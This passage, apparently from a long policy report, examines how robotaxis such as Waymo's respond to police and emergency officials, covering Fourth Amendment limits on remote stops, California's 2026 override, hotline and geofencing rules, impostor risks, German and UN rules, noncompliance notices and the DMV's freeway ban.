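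Passengers also can't easily predict when Waymo will intervene. Its published policy allows staff to access live video in "more urgent circumstances", but the company didn't answer Associated Press's questions about how it learned of the boys' behaviour. The Los Angeles Times reported another case, in which a witness told Waymo about three boys sitting on a moving car's window ledges and the car didn't stop. Some people quoted in IBTimes UK's *Can Your Robotaxi Snitch on You?* feared that such cars would one day round up protesters. That is speculation, but a company policy is weak protection against such use because the company can change it.

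### When police stop a car remotely

In San Mateo, the police relied on Waymo's cooperation. Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* (2015) had discussed giving police direct control more than a decade earlier. Two incidents suggest why police might want that power. In June 2026, a burglar stole activewear from a San Francisco yoga studio and left in a Waymo. Insurance Journal's *How to Get Autonomous Cars to Pull Over for Police* (2019) describes a California officer following a Tesla at 70 miles per hour while its driver was slumped over and didn't respond to lights or sirens.

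Law professor Elizabeth Joh's *Automated Seizures* (2019) examines what happens to the law of traffic stops when police can carry them out remotely and automatically. A traffic stop is a seizure because police compel the car to halt. The Supreme Court held in *Brendlin v. California* (2007) that such a stop seizes the passengers as well as the driver.

Under *California v. Hodari D.* (1991), a person who ignores an officer's order to stop isn't seized until they give in or the police catch them. A passenger in a driverless car can't ignore a remote order to stop, because the software carries it out. The seizure would therefore begin when the car stopped, possibly before the passenger knew that police were involved.

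To make a stop, police generally need either probable cause to believe that someone has broken a traffic law or reasonable suspicion of a crime, which requires specific facts and not just a hunch. As Pearl explains in *The Fourth Amendment in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, the Supreme Court lets officers use a minor traffic violation as a pretext for investigating something else. The Court also accepts reasonable mistakes of fact, so the San Mateo stop isn't unlawful just because the boys' gun turned out to be a toy.

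Pearl expected driverless cars to break few traffic laws, which would leave police with few pretexts to stop them. The school bus violations and other cases suggest this was optimistic. But police would still need some sign of a crime to investigate one, and a car with no one in it shows them few signs. A car that rides low at the back might be carrying drugs or books, and Pearl thinks stopping it on that basis alone would violate the Fourth Amendment.

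The remote stops Joh discusses matter even if these legal standards stay the same, because police could make more of them. A conventional stop takes up an officer and a patrol car, while a remote one might take a few clicks, or none if software does it.

Suppose an officer can make ten conventional stops in a shift, while software compares the riders on 100,000 driverless trips a day with a list of wanted people. If the software wrongly matches one trip in a thousand, it would stop 100 cars a day by mistake. These numbers are invented, but even a fairly accurate system can make many mistaken stops if it checks everyone.

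Courts might allow much of this. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court voted 8–1 to uphold a stop made after a database check showed that the vehicle's owner had a revoked licence. The officer assumed the owner was driving. *The Originalist Road Not Taken in Kansas v. Glover* argues that the Court's approach to reasonable suspicion makes it nearly impossible to address the social effects of policing with such technology.

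*Delaware v. Prouse* (1979) forbids police to stop drivers at random to check their papers. Read with *Glover*, it suggests that a computer might be allowed to check every car and stop each match, but not to stop every car. A robotaxi is owned by a company, so the inference in *Glover* that the owner is driving wouldn't help police identify the passenger, and they would need the booking records.

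Remote stops could also make policing safer. As Pearl summarises Joh, passengers may be unable to flee in the car, and police could learn more about them before approaching. Woods (2019) also argued, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-escalation*, that driverless cars could make stops less dangerous. But information from inside a car calms a stop only if it is accurate and reassuring. In San Mateo, the company controlled the car and could see inside it, but officers still approached with raised weapons.

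Joh also worried about who would benefit. In Motherboard's *Self-Driving Cars Mean Cops Won't Have Excuses to Pull People Over*, she predicted that wealthier people would adopt driverless cars first while poorer drivers faced the same stops as before. Woods (2022) develops this concern about people who remain in ordinary cars in *Conventional Traffic Policing in the Age of Automated Driving*. Robotaxis reduce the concern somewhat because riders don't have to buy the car.

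Pearl considers a law that would make consent to police stops a condition of using a driverless car, modelled on laws for drunk-driving tests. Those laws, however, generally apply when an officer already has reason to suspect that the driver is drunk. Consent to all stops would remove the need for suspicion just as stops became almost effortless. Roseman (2013), in *When Autonomous Vehicles Take Over the Road*, opposed any increase in the government's power to stop cars, warning that it "could be devastating to our privacy".

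*Deprogramming Bias* proposes letting drivers use data about their vehicle's technology to argue that a stop was a pretext, and excluding evidence found in pretextual stops. This would help people facing charges but would do little for a passenger whom police stop by mistake and release after ten minutes, because there is no evidence to exclude. A record of every remote stop, with the officer's name and a reason entered before the car halts, would reveal those mistakes too.

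### What makes an official worth obeying?

In the philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account, *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a person normally has legitimate authority over others if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by following that person's orders than by relying on their own judgment. The order then replaces their judgment instead of being one more consideration to weigh.

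In the off-switch models, by contrast, the robot treats an officer's signal as evidence and combines it with its own estimate. A car built on Raz's account would not reconsider the officer's order each time its planner rated another lane higher. Because the car has no interests of its own, the test has to be whether the people it affects would be better off if it followed the officer.

At a crash, the police officer's order should usually count over the passenger's or the company's. The officer may know about a danger that the car can't detect, such as a leaking tank. Even without such knowledge, someone has to decide which line of traffic goes first, and it is safer for everyone to follow one mediocre plan than for different people to follow several good ones. The officer also has legal authority, which doesn't depend on being right. People obey lawful orders at the scene and challenge them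 later because they can't settle the dispute in the middle of an intersection.

These grounds give different answers when something is wrong with the order or the person giving it.

| Ground for obeying | The officer is mistaken | The officer is abusing the power | The "officer" is an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal office | Obey if the order is lawful, and complain afterwards | No duty once the order exceeds the officer's powers | No duty |
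| Better knowledge of the scene | Obey unless the car has better information on that point | Little reason, because the order doesn't serve the purpose of that knowledge | The uniform is no evidence, but a warning might still be true |
| Coordination | Usually obey, because other drivers are doing so | Little reason if the order singles out one car | Follow only if breaking from the traffic would be more dangerous |

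A bystander who directs cars around a crash before the police arrive holds no official position, but drivers may have good reason to follow their directions. An officer who stops an ex-partner's taxi does hold one, and perhaps carries a real badge, but the order doesn't draw on special knowledge of the road or help coordinate traffic. In Raz's account, authority also varies by subject, so an officer may be worth obeying on which lane to use but not on which clinic or political meeting a passenger may visit.

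Raz also makes a useful distinction between obvious mistakes and large ones. Someone adding up thirty numbers could be out by thousands and not notice without repeating the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a fraction, a whole-number answer is obviously wrong. A person who accepts an authority can reject obvious mistakes like this without redoing all its work. Similarly, a car could refuse to follow a wave towards a visible river but accept a detour that its planner calculates is too long.

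### Strangers in the road and false officers

Software that obeys too readily can put passengers in danger. Pedestrians have harassed Waymo riders, for example, by blocking their cars. A passenger trapped this way shouldn't be able to order the car to push through, but should be able to order it to leave by any clear route, including in reverse. Waymo's "Pull Over" control is the wrong one for this situation. The car should accept the passenger's word that there is a threat, because leaving unnecessarily would usually do no harm, whereas staying could expose the passenger to an assault. If there is no clear route, the car should keep its doors locked against the person outside while remote staff call the police.

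However, the car shouldn't leave if a real officer has stopped it, if it has just hit someone, or if moving would endanger people nearby. The passenger's word also shouldn't be enough when the passenger appears to be the threat. The boys in San Mateo might well have chosen to leave if they had known the police were coming.

Someone posing as a police officer can exploit the car's obedience, and could do more harm by phoning the company than by imitating police lights and sirens. By claiming that a passenger is armed, the caller could get the company to stop a particular person's taxi where the caller wants and mislead the passenger about why.

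The company therefore needs a way to verify an official's identity and authority before letting them control an occupied car. It can accept weaker proof for an order that keeps the car out of a street, since obeying a false one usually causes only a detour. An order to unlock the doors or take the passenger somewhere else should require much stronger proof.

Slashdot's *When Should Cops Be Allowed To Take Control of Self-Driving Cars?* relays the journalist Will Oremus's question of whether a passenger could override a police stop. Police stops would be pointless if passengers could always override them, but a passenger with no override could not resist someone who tricked the company into stopping the car. A reasonable compromise is to let the passenger demand verification of the order and a safe place to wait during the check.

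### A ranking and two hard cases

These arguments suggest an order of priority for conflicting instructions:

1. preventing immediate danger to someone's life
2. verified officials acting within their powers
3. the passenger
4. the company

The company's orders come last because its wishes are partly commercial and it already has the most practical control. It can refuse to carry someone, but it shouldn't be able to keep a passenger in the car for its own convenience.

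Suppose a woman is alone in a driverless taxi at 1 am when a man in a dark uniform steps out of an unmarked car and raises his palm. The taxi stops because he is in the way. She says he isn't a police officer and tells the taxi to go.

Nobody has verified that the man is a police officer, so the passenger's order comes first. The taxi reverses and drives slowly to a lit petrol station with its hazard lights on, while the company asks the police dispatcher whether an officer is making a stop there. Police often advise human drivers to do much the same when they doubt that an officer is real. If the man is an officer, he loses a few minutes. If he only wanted to keep traffic off a damaged bridge, the taxi has already complied by backing away.

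The ranking works less well if the man is a real officer stopping the passenger for personal reasons. The taxi waits for him because the dispatcher confirms his identity, but that doesn't show he is using his powers honestly. Asking why he is stopping her and requesting a second officer would help, though he could lie about the reason.

In another case, a taxi is taking a man with severe chest pain to hospital. An officer closes the road ahead because ambulances need it to reach a fire. The man begs the car to continue. Lives may be at risk either way, so both orders fall under the first rule, and the ranking doesn't determine which one the car should follow.

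Here Raz's question is more helpful. The officer knows why the road is closed and is coordinating several ambulances, but doesn't know about the man. The car should have its remote staff tell the officer, who might wave it through or send a paramedic over. If the staff can't reach the officer quickly and the detour takes three minutes, the car should take it, because driving into the ambulances' path could delay several patients. A detour of half an hour might justify stopping at the closure and calling an ambulance to the car instead.

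A deeper problem with the ranking is that its first rule doesn't specify who decides that a life is in danger. With a driverless car, that will often be the company's software or staff, so the company, though ranked last, can overrule everyone else by declaring an emergency. In San Mateo, what looked like gunfire justified overruling the passengers under this ranking, but the company had misread a toy.

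Dropping the first rule would be worse, since the car would have to keep driving while a passenger with a real gun fired from the window. A better response is to limit what the company can do on its own judgment. It could stop the car where people can safely get out, call 911 and tell the passengers the truth unless that would endanger someone. It would need a verified police request with its own legal basis to detain them or take them to a place the police have chosen.

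In San Mateo, these limits would probably still have allowed the stop, and perhaps the ruse. They would not have allowed either if the only concern had been drinking. But the company would still decide what looks like a gun. Outsiders could check how often it was right only if it kept the video, so better oversight would mean keeping more recordings of passengers.

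## Emergency override under California's 2026 rules

Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless cars in California have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The deadline comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), which also covers a voice link at the vehicle, manual takeover and geofencing. The California DMV wrote most of the bill into its permit rules on 28 April 2026. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* applies to testing, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies to commercial services such as Waymo's.

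The statute gives most of these powers to "emergency response officials", an open-ended group that includes dispatchers, peace officers and first responders.

| Means | Who may use it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Phone line | Any emergency response official | Pick up within 30 seconds, whenever its vehicles are on public roads |
| Voice link at the vehicle | Any official near the vehicle | Connect the official to remote staff within 30 seconds |
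| Remote control | Remote staff, at an official's request | Have staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as directed |
| Manual override, where fitted | Police and firefighters, in an emergency | Give them access and training |
| Geofencing message | Any official, once the company has explained how to send one | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |

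The statute exempts heavy commercial trucks from its voice link and override provisions, but their operators must still have the phone line and act on geofencing messages.

None of these provisions specifies how a company must check an official's identity, so each company decides how much proof to ask for. The deployment rules require companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". That wording better fits a hacker sending forged instructions to a car than a caller lying to the hotline operator.

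If a company can't meet these duties, the DMV can cut its fleet, service area or hours, require a person in the car, or suspend its permit. The statute also bars the DMV from renewing a permit, or expanding where and when the cars may drive, unless the company certifies full compliance. Refusing renewal is a weak threat against Waymo because a commercial deployment permit has no expiry date, but refusing expansion is a stronger one while the company is still adding territory.

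### What the 30-second rule covers

The 30 seconds run until a person answers. Neither the statute nor the DMV's rules set a deadline for moving the car after that.

The statute and the DMV's rules also differ on who has to answer. The statute requires an operator who is aware of all the company's vehicles on public roads and can immobilise or move them. Under the DMV's rules, the company certifies that "remote operations support personnel" will answer, and separately that it has personnel who can immobilise or move the car. The DMV counts customer support and dispatching as remote operations support, so a company could arguably satisfy the DMV's wording with a customer service agent who picks up in ten seconds and then transfers the call. This would be hard to reconcile with the statute.

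The word "or" creates another loophole. The operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, *or* make it move as directed, and a company could argue that one of these is enough. Immobilising a car does not help when it is already stationary across a fire station's exit, so the sensible reading is that staff need all three abilities and use whichever the official asks for.

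According to the California State Assembly, remote assistants and remote drivers must both be able to follow first responders' instructions. The DMV is more explicit about heavy trucks. The company must certify that its remote staff will comply with an officer's commands during a traffic stop or inspection, and won't make the truck move unless an officer directs it. The same promise would have barred Cruise's staff from sending a stopped car across the intersection on their own initiative, as they did on Clement Street in 2022.

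The voice link lets an officer speak to a remote employee without finding a phone number. It doesn't let the officer control the car directly by voice, so shouted commands will have no more effect on the car than they did in Los Angeles.

### Does every car need a manual override?

California regulates manual overrides in autonomous vehicles that have them, but doesn't require companies to install them. The statute's override provision applies to vehicles "equipped with an override system", and the corresponding DMV rule is also conditional, beginning with "If". Some official descriptions, however, suggest that overrides are mandatory. For example, the California DMV's press release announcing the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the requirements.

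California's rules probably do not require manual controls in every car, although one certification requirement could reasonably be read that way on its own. An older part of the Vehicle Code requires companies to certify that an operator can take control in several ways, including through the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, and the deployment rules repeat this requirement. But the code's definition of "operator" includes a person outside the car who starts the automated system. The deployment rules also provide for vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals, as long as they meet federal safety standards or have an exemption.

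A later bill, SB 1246, supports the reading that existing law does not require a manual override. The Assembly Committee on Transportation wrote in its analysis, *SB 1246* (2026), that the bill "goes a step further" than existing law by requiring one.

The committee noted that Waymo's cars have an override, while Zoox's purpose-built vehicles have no steering wheel. It recommended limiting the new requirement to vehicles with manual controls. For other vehicles, remote staff would have to be able to put the vehicle in neutral so that responders could push it, drive it as an official directed, or switch it off and keep it still. If the vehicle still couldn't be moved, the company would have to send a technician or a tow truck immediately. Existing law doesn't specify most of this, so a fire crew dealing with a Zoox vehicle depends heavily on whoever answers its call.

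Vehicle design is largely a federal matter, and the committee warned that federal law might block parts of SB 1246. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, raises the same possibility for the voice link that California already requires.

The existing override provision gives access to "law enforcement and firefighters" but doesn't mention paramedics, although the DMV counts emergency medical personnel as first responders. Many ambulance crews include firefighters, but a crew without one would have to ask the company's remote staff for permission to move the car, even if the override was within reach.

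### Taking over a Waymo

Before driving a Waymo away, an officer has to contact the company, through its hotline or a button on the steering wheel, to have the car put in manual mode. According to the Culver City Police Department's *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024), a bulletin for the department's officers, they identify themselves and, if they phoned the hotline, give the car's licence plate or location. They then follow the representative's instructions until the self-driving system is off.

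The details may have changed since, because the DMV now requires companies to review their plans for responders at least once a year. The plans must explain how to tell whether a car is in autonomous mode, how to turn it off, and how to confirm that it is off, which matters to a firefighter standing in front of the car.

The bulletin doesn't mention a badge number, a password or a call back to the police station. Waymo may use checks that the bulletin leaves out. If the officer calls from inside the car, the staff may also see a uniform on the interior camera, but a uniform is weak evidence because people can buy one.

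Manual mode won't let an officer drive the Jaguar if an airbag has gone off, because its electric propulsion shuts down. The officer will need Waymo's support team or a tow truck.

### One blocked ambulance

Suppose a driverless car has stopped across a narrow street and an ambulance can't get past. The table lists estimates of how many seconds each method takes to clear the way. Only the 30-second maximum for an answer comes from the law. The other figures are rough guesses for a crew that knows the procedure.

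| Step | Phone line | Voice link | Waymo's manual mode | A car the crew can simply drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realise that the car isn't going to move | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Find the number and dial, or walk to the car | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait for an answer | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Say who is calling and, by phone, which car it is | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Explain the problem, or get manual mode authorised | 20 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
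| Get the car out of the way | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **160** | **125** | **120** | **60** |

The figure for manual mode is plausible. At the Austin shooting, an officer took less than two minutes to get a Waymo moved, according to The Texas Tribune, and the corresponding steps in the table take 100 seconds.

Getting into the driver's seat saves almost no time over using the voice link, because the crew still has to wait for Waymo to answer and authorise manual mode. If the crew could drive the car without authorisation, it would be clear a minute sooner, but it would also be easier to steal. The "golden key" that responders proposed at the Texas meeting would avoid most of the delay, but anyone who stole or copied it could take any company's cars.

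The 30-second rule also addresses little of the delay shown in the table. Even if Waymo answered the phone instantly, the ambulance would still wait 130 seconds. A large identification number on the roof and doors would help, because the caller could read it out without walking round the car to find the plate. Routing calls through the ambulance dispatcher would also help, because the dispatcher already has the hotline number and knows where the ambulance is.

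Sometimes the crew is better off taking another route than trying to override the car. The ambulance in Austin turned around and took another street, which may well have been quicker than waiting for the car.

### What has to happen within two minutes

A geofencing message could prevent the blockage if it reached the company early enough. The official identifies an area by address, intersection or coordinates and sets how long it should stay closed. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

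The company therefore meets the two-minute limit if it sends its instruction in time, even if cars are still inside the area. The DMV's press release is stricter, stating that any car inside the zone "must exit", that no more may enter, and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The rules themselves require only that the company send the instruction.

The earlier draft that the California DMV (2025) revised was closer to the press release. It prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that had closed it allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute. The DMV agreed and rewrote the definition, as its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains.

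Under the earlier text, a geofenced area stayed closed until the agency reopened it. Under the final rules, the closure expires at the time the official first gave, unless an official extends it. A commander who expects a fire to last an hour must therefore remember to contact every company again if it lasts longer. If the commander forgets, the order would end too early, as it did in the 8 May crash, but this time because of the rules themselves. A simple fix would be to require the company to ask the dispatcher before reopening the area.

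The office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), the bill's author, called the geofencing "opt-in". Under the statute, the choice appears to belong to the emergency agencies. Once an official gives notice of wanting to send messages, the company can't decline to take part and has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. But a small fire department that has never given notice may not know how to send a message when it needs to.

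California's rule doesn't apply in Texas, but the Austin shooting illustrates how much time cars might have to leave an emergency area under it. A Waymo blocked an ambulance about eight minutes after the first emergency call. If a dispatcher had sent a geofencing message four minutes after that call, a company following the rule would have had to direct its cars out by the sixth minute. The cars would then have had about two minutes to leave. That is enough for a moving car a few blocks away, but perhaps not for one picking up a passenger or waiting behind a police car.

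The geofencing provisions don't mention passengers, who complicate the car's exit from the area. Someone whose destination is inside the area can usually get out at the edge and walk, if it's safe. A passenger already in the area should normally leave with the car. But if the car is driving away from a shooting at a bar and the passenger's child is still inside, the passenger may want to get out, and locking the doors would be hard to justify. The car could stop briefly where it won't block anyone, warn the passenger and open the door.

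People who have ordered a car to escape danger also lose their ride when the company tells its fleet to stay away. Keeping the cars out is probably right when ambulances need the street. The company's app could direct those people to a pickup point outside the area, preferably one they can reach safely.

A badly drawn geofence can also obstruct the emergency vehicles it is meant to help. Under the statute, officials should base the duration on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, but there is no limit on the size of the area. If dozens of cars leave a large area by the same two streets, they can block the ambulances coming in. The geofence message would be more useful if it listed the streets that must stay clear.

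### Dead links, busy lines and false officials

Most of these methods need a working data connection to the car. The DMV requires companies to certify that they use a redundant communications network, monitor the connection continuously, and have described what the car will do if the connection weakens or fails, but it doesn't prescribe what the car should do in that case.

If a Waymo loses its connection, an officer can still reach the staff by phone, but the staff can't send the car a new goal and probably can't put it in manual mode. Opening a door should still disable the self-driving system, so a fire crew could work next to the car without worrying that it would drive off. Responders would have to push or tow the car off the road. A widespread power cut might also take down the officers' phones, and then they couldn't call the staff either.

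Busy phone lines are a more likely problem. The companies must ensure that calls are answered within 30 seconds, and the rule makes no exception for busy periods. But a hotline can back up, as the queue for Waymo's remote assistants did in the blackout.

Suppose four people staff a hotline, each call takes four minutes on average, and calls arrive at random. These numbers are invented, and the results come from the standard formula for call centres.

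| Calls per hour | Staff | Share of callers waiting more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 1% |
| 45 | 4 | 45% |
| 45 | 7 | 2% |
| 60 | 4 | Nearly everyone, and the queue keeps growing |

On an ordinary night, the company would seem to meet the rule comfortably. If the number of calls tripled, almost half the callers would wait too long, even though the four staff would still be idle a quarter of the time. A company that staffs its line for average demand would fail to meet the rule in a blackout, as San Francisco's 53-minute call suggests. A recording that answered in two seconds wouldn't comply either, because the rule requires a person.

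People posing as officials exploit the system's need to work quickly. Officials can send geofencing messages by "commonly available communication methods", which presumably include email and phone, and people can forge both. The 30 business days for setting up a new agency would be a good time to agree on passwords or approved sender addresses. Even so, someone who stole a dispatcher's login could clear one company's taxis out of a district on a busy evening, which would cause inconvenience and lost income but put few people in danger.

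A request to move or unlock a particular car calls for stronger proof, which takes time to check. If Waymo spent a minute phoning the police dispatcher to confirm the caller's identity, the ambulance in the example would wait 220 seconds instead of 160. It would be better to take harmless steps at once. Staff could immobilise an empty car, or move it ten metres to the kerb, for any caller who sounded credible, and insist on confirmation before handing over the controls. Cruise's employee in Austin, who didn't believe the caller was a police officer, might then have moved the car without having to confirm it.

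### Germany, the United Nations and the industry

Germany's road traffic act has had rules for driverless vehicles since 2021. They centre on a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres when it can't continue without breaking traffic rules. The vehicle must propose manoeuvres and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge them. In this respect, the supervisor resembles Waymo's remote assistants.

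If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the German vehicle must also reject it and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. This statutory requirement is close to the intelligent disobedience that Mirsky and Stone wanted from a robot guide dog. In the earlier example of a police officer waving a taxi into a flooded street, the supervisor couldn't force the taxi in if its software classified the water as dangerous. The requirement has the same weakness as intelligent disobedience, since a false alarm would make the vehicle reject a good order.

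German law is clearer than California's on two other points. Both the passengers and the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle, which then brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The vehicle must do the same if it loses its radio connection, whereas California asks the company to describe its own plan. But the German act requires the supervisor to contact the passengers "without delay" after such a stop, which is harder to enforce than a deadline in seconds. California's rules are also more useful to a firefighter, because they specify how emergency officials can reach the company and what its staff must be able to do.

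UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, covers an easier case, in which a person in the driver's seat can take over by steering, braking or accelerating. It is therefore little help to an officer standing beside an empty taxi. A UN working group has since drafted a broader regulation that also covers vehicles without drivers. The draft relies mainly on the manufacturer's own safety case and on audits of how the company manages safety. California now uses this approach for permits, alongside its fixed time limits.

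The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice for responder interactions is voluntary. It can give companies a common starting point, but a police department can't use it to require a company to answer its calls.

### Are companies meeting the limits?

It isn't yet clear whether companies have met the 30-second and two-minute limits since 1 July. The time a car stayed in place doesn't prove whether the company answered in time. The dozens of Waymos that got stuck near the Presidio three days after the limits took effect would be a good first case to check. If San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo that night, their phone records should show how long they waited, as the records did after the blackout.

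The state's new data can't be used to answer the question directly. The monthly reports on immobilised vehicles started no earlier than late August, because the DMV gave companies 120 days to prepare. The California State Assembly's list of their required contents doesn't include how long an official waited for an answer. The two-minute limit is even harder to check from the street, because only the company knows when it sent its instruction.

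SB 1246 would have filled part of this gap by requiring companies to report response times. The version the Senate passed 27 to 9 also required one remote worker for every five passenger vehicles. If all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles were running, the company would need 600 remote workers on duty instead of about 70.

The Assembly Committee on Transportation cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person could best supervise five to seven automated vehicles and could cope with nine for a short time. The study only weakly supports applying the same ratio to Waymo, because Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch vehicles continuously, while Waymo's assistants respond when a car asks for help. The committee recommended dropping the ratio and suggested waiting to see how companies comply with the 30-second rule. The industry's trade association also wanted to wait.

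Waiting makes sense only if somebody records the results. A company's phone system already logs when a call arrives and when someone answers, and its servers can log when a geofencing message arrives and when the instruction goes out. The DMV could ask for those logs each month, including the slowest calls, because the average could look good even if nobody answered during a blackout.

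## Who answers when a driverless vehicle disobeys

Early one Saturday in September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The car pulled over for the officers and connected them to a Waymo employee, according to KTNV's *Waymo self-driving car gets pulled over by police for an illegal U-turn*.

The Waymo car had obeyed the order to stop, but the officers had nobody to cite for its U-turn. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol explained in Carrier Management (2025) that police could leave a parking ticket on a vehicle but could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. The officers reported the U-turn to the company as a glitch.

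### California's notice of noncompliance

A California traffic ticket counts against the driver's licence, and a driver who gets enough tickets can lose it. Software has no licence, so the state created the notice of noncompliance, which police issue to the manufacturer. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the manufacturer is "responsible for correcting the behavior".

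In the California DMV's four-step procedure after a traffic stop, the officer records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate. The officer must also confirm that the automated driving system was engaged. An empty driver's seat doesn't prove this, because someone may have been driving the vehicle remotely.

1. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene.
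2. The company has 72 hours from receiving the notice to send it to the DMV.
3. If the officer marked the notice for priority review, because the car's driving seemed to put people at risk of injury, the company has only 24 hours.
4. The DMV reviews the notice. It can demand the car's sensor data, its steering and braking commands, and audio and video of the stop.

The DMV therefore relies on the company to report its own car. It is also unclear when the 72 hours begin if the car is empty. The company could argue that it received the notice only when an employee opened the glove compartment.

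Staff of the California State Assembly criticised this arrangement before a hearing in June 2026. They said police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice and have no clear way to check that the company did. The first point applies only to stops like the one in San Bruno, when the company alone sends the DMV its copy. An officer who writes a notice without stopping the car must send copies to both the DMV and the company within 72 hours.

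The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warned manufacturers that they could lose their permits for failing to forward a notice of noncompliance to the department. The DMV can enforce this only if it learns that the notice exists. Having officers email the DMV a copy after every stop would be a simple fix.

The staff also noted that the law specifies no penalty for the violation itself. Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* quotes the DMV's answer that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that is "unable to remediate the issue". These sanctions are much harsher than a traffic fine, but they are far too harsh for one U-turn, so a company can probably expect nothing to happen after most notices.

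A company can also contest a notice. Under the statute, which FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025) reproduces, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. Notices for ignoring a police officer may be especially easy to contest, because a manufacturer could argue that a car that lost sight of the officer didn't disobey wilfully.

Police could start issuing notices on 1 July 2026, the date given in both the DMV's rules and its memo. The Assembly's staff instead gave 1 January 2026, and in April *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that police could already issue them. The January date is impossible because the statute had no effect until the DMV issued its rules on 28 April.

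The DMV does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued since then.

### Fines or a record?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, doesn't think the missing fine matters much. He told Rodriguez that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that the argument that "just keeping score" is enough had some validity. He thinks the important thing is what happens as a result.

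Waymo's parking tickets support his point about fines. Dnistran reports in *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* that the company has received $9,325 in tickets in Austin since 2024 for a fleet of roughly 200 cars, or less than $50 a car. In San Francisco, Waymo received over $65,000 in parking tickets and other citations in 2024. A company providing half a million trips a week can treat such sums as a running cost.

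The industry has said little about the notices. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association praised the DMV's rules as a "clear, workable path" but did not address the ticketing provisions. Before the rules arrived, Waymo said that California regulators already oversaw it closely.

Tracking notices is the better idea, but a raw count would be misleading. California can suspend a human driver who gets four points in a year, and a typical moving violation is one point. A person who got one point every ten years would have a good record. If each car in a fleet of 4,488, the size of Waymo's, had the same record, the fleet would collect more than one point a day and reach the four-point limit within four days. The DMV would have to consider notices relative to miles driven, which companies now report to it.

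The score also depends on whether police write notices. San Bruno has 50 officers, and they could easily skip a form that leads to no visible result. If they do, the company's record will look better even though its cars drive no differently. The DMV could reduce this risk by telling officers what it did with each notice.

### The freeway ban

The DMV imposed a much stronger sanction on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 the next day.

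The DMV said it imposed the restriction because the cars posed an "imminent hazard" after repeatedly driving into construction zones where people were working, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Under the DMV's rules, such a finding lets a restriction take effect at once. The company has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. News reports don't mention whether Waymo asked for a hearing.

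Before the 2026 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, it had to get the company to agree to halve its fleet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had taken formal action against only two companies. It revoked Pony.ai's permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021, and Cruise's after claims that the company had misrepresented the 2023 dragging crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

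The power to restrict one type of road is useful because a regulator is more likely to use it than to shut down a whole service, though a restriction can still be expensive for the company. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman called the freeway ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and expected Waymo to lose mainly airport trips, which he considered a huge part of the value it could gain.

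Waymo paused commercial freeway rides everywhere else on the same day. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company kept testing on freeways with people behind the wheel and gave no date for resuming rides. The ban was still in place at the end of November, and Rivers reported that Waymo was working on a fix.

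Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions to get California's freeway ban lifted, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV's rules require the company to submit data describing how it has addressed the problem, but they set no passing standard and don't require an outside test. The decision therefore depends on how hard the department questions the company's evidence.

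The ban also doesn't cover city streets, where the cars meet most police officers and fire crews. The DMV may have had the power to go further, because its rules let it immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving software. Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes seems to cover its whole fleet, and the remedy isn't finished. But the ban already keeps the cars off freeways, including the closed lanes, so suspending the fleet over that recall would have been excessive.

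### When the fix doesn't hold

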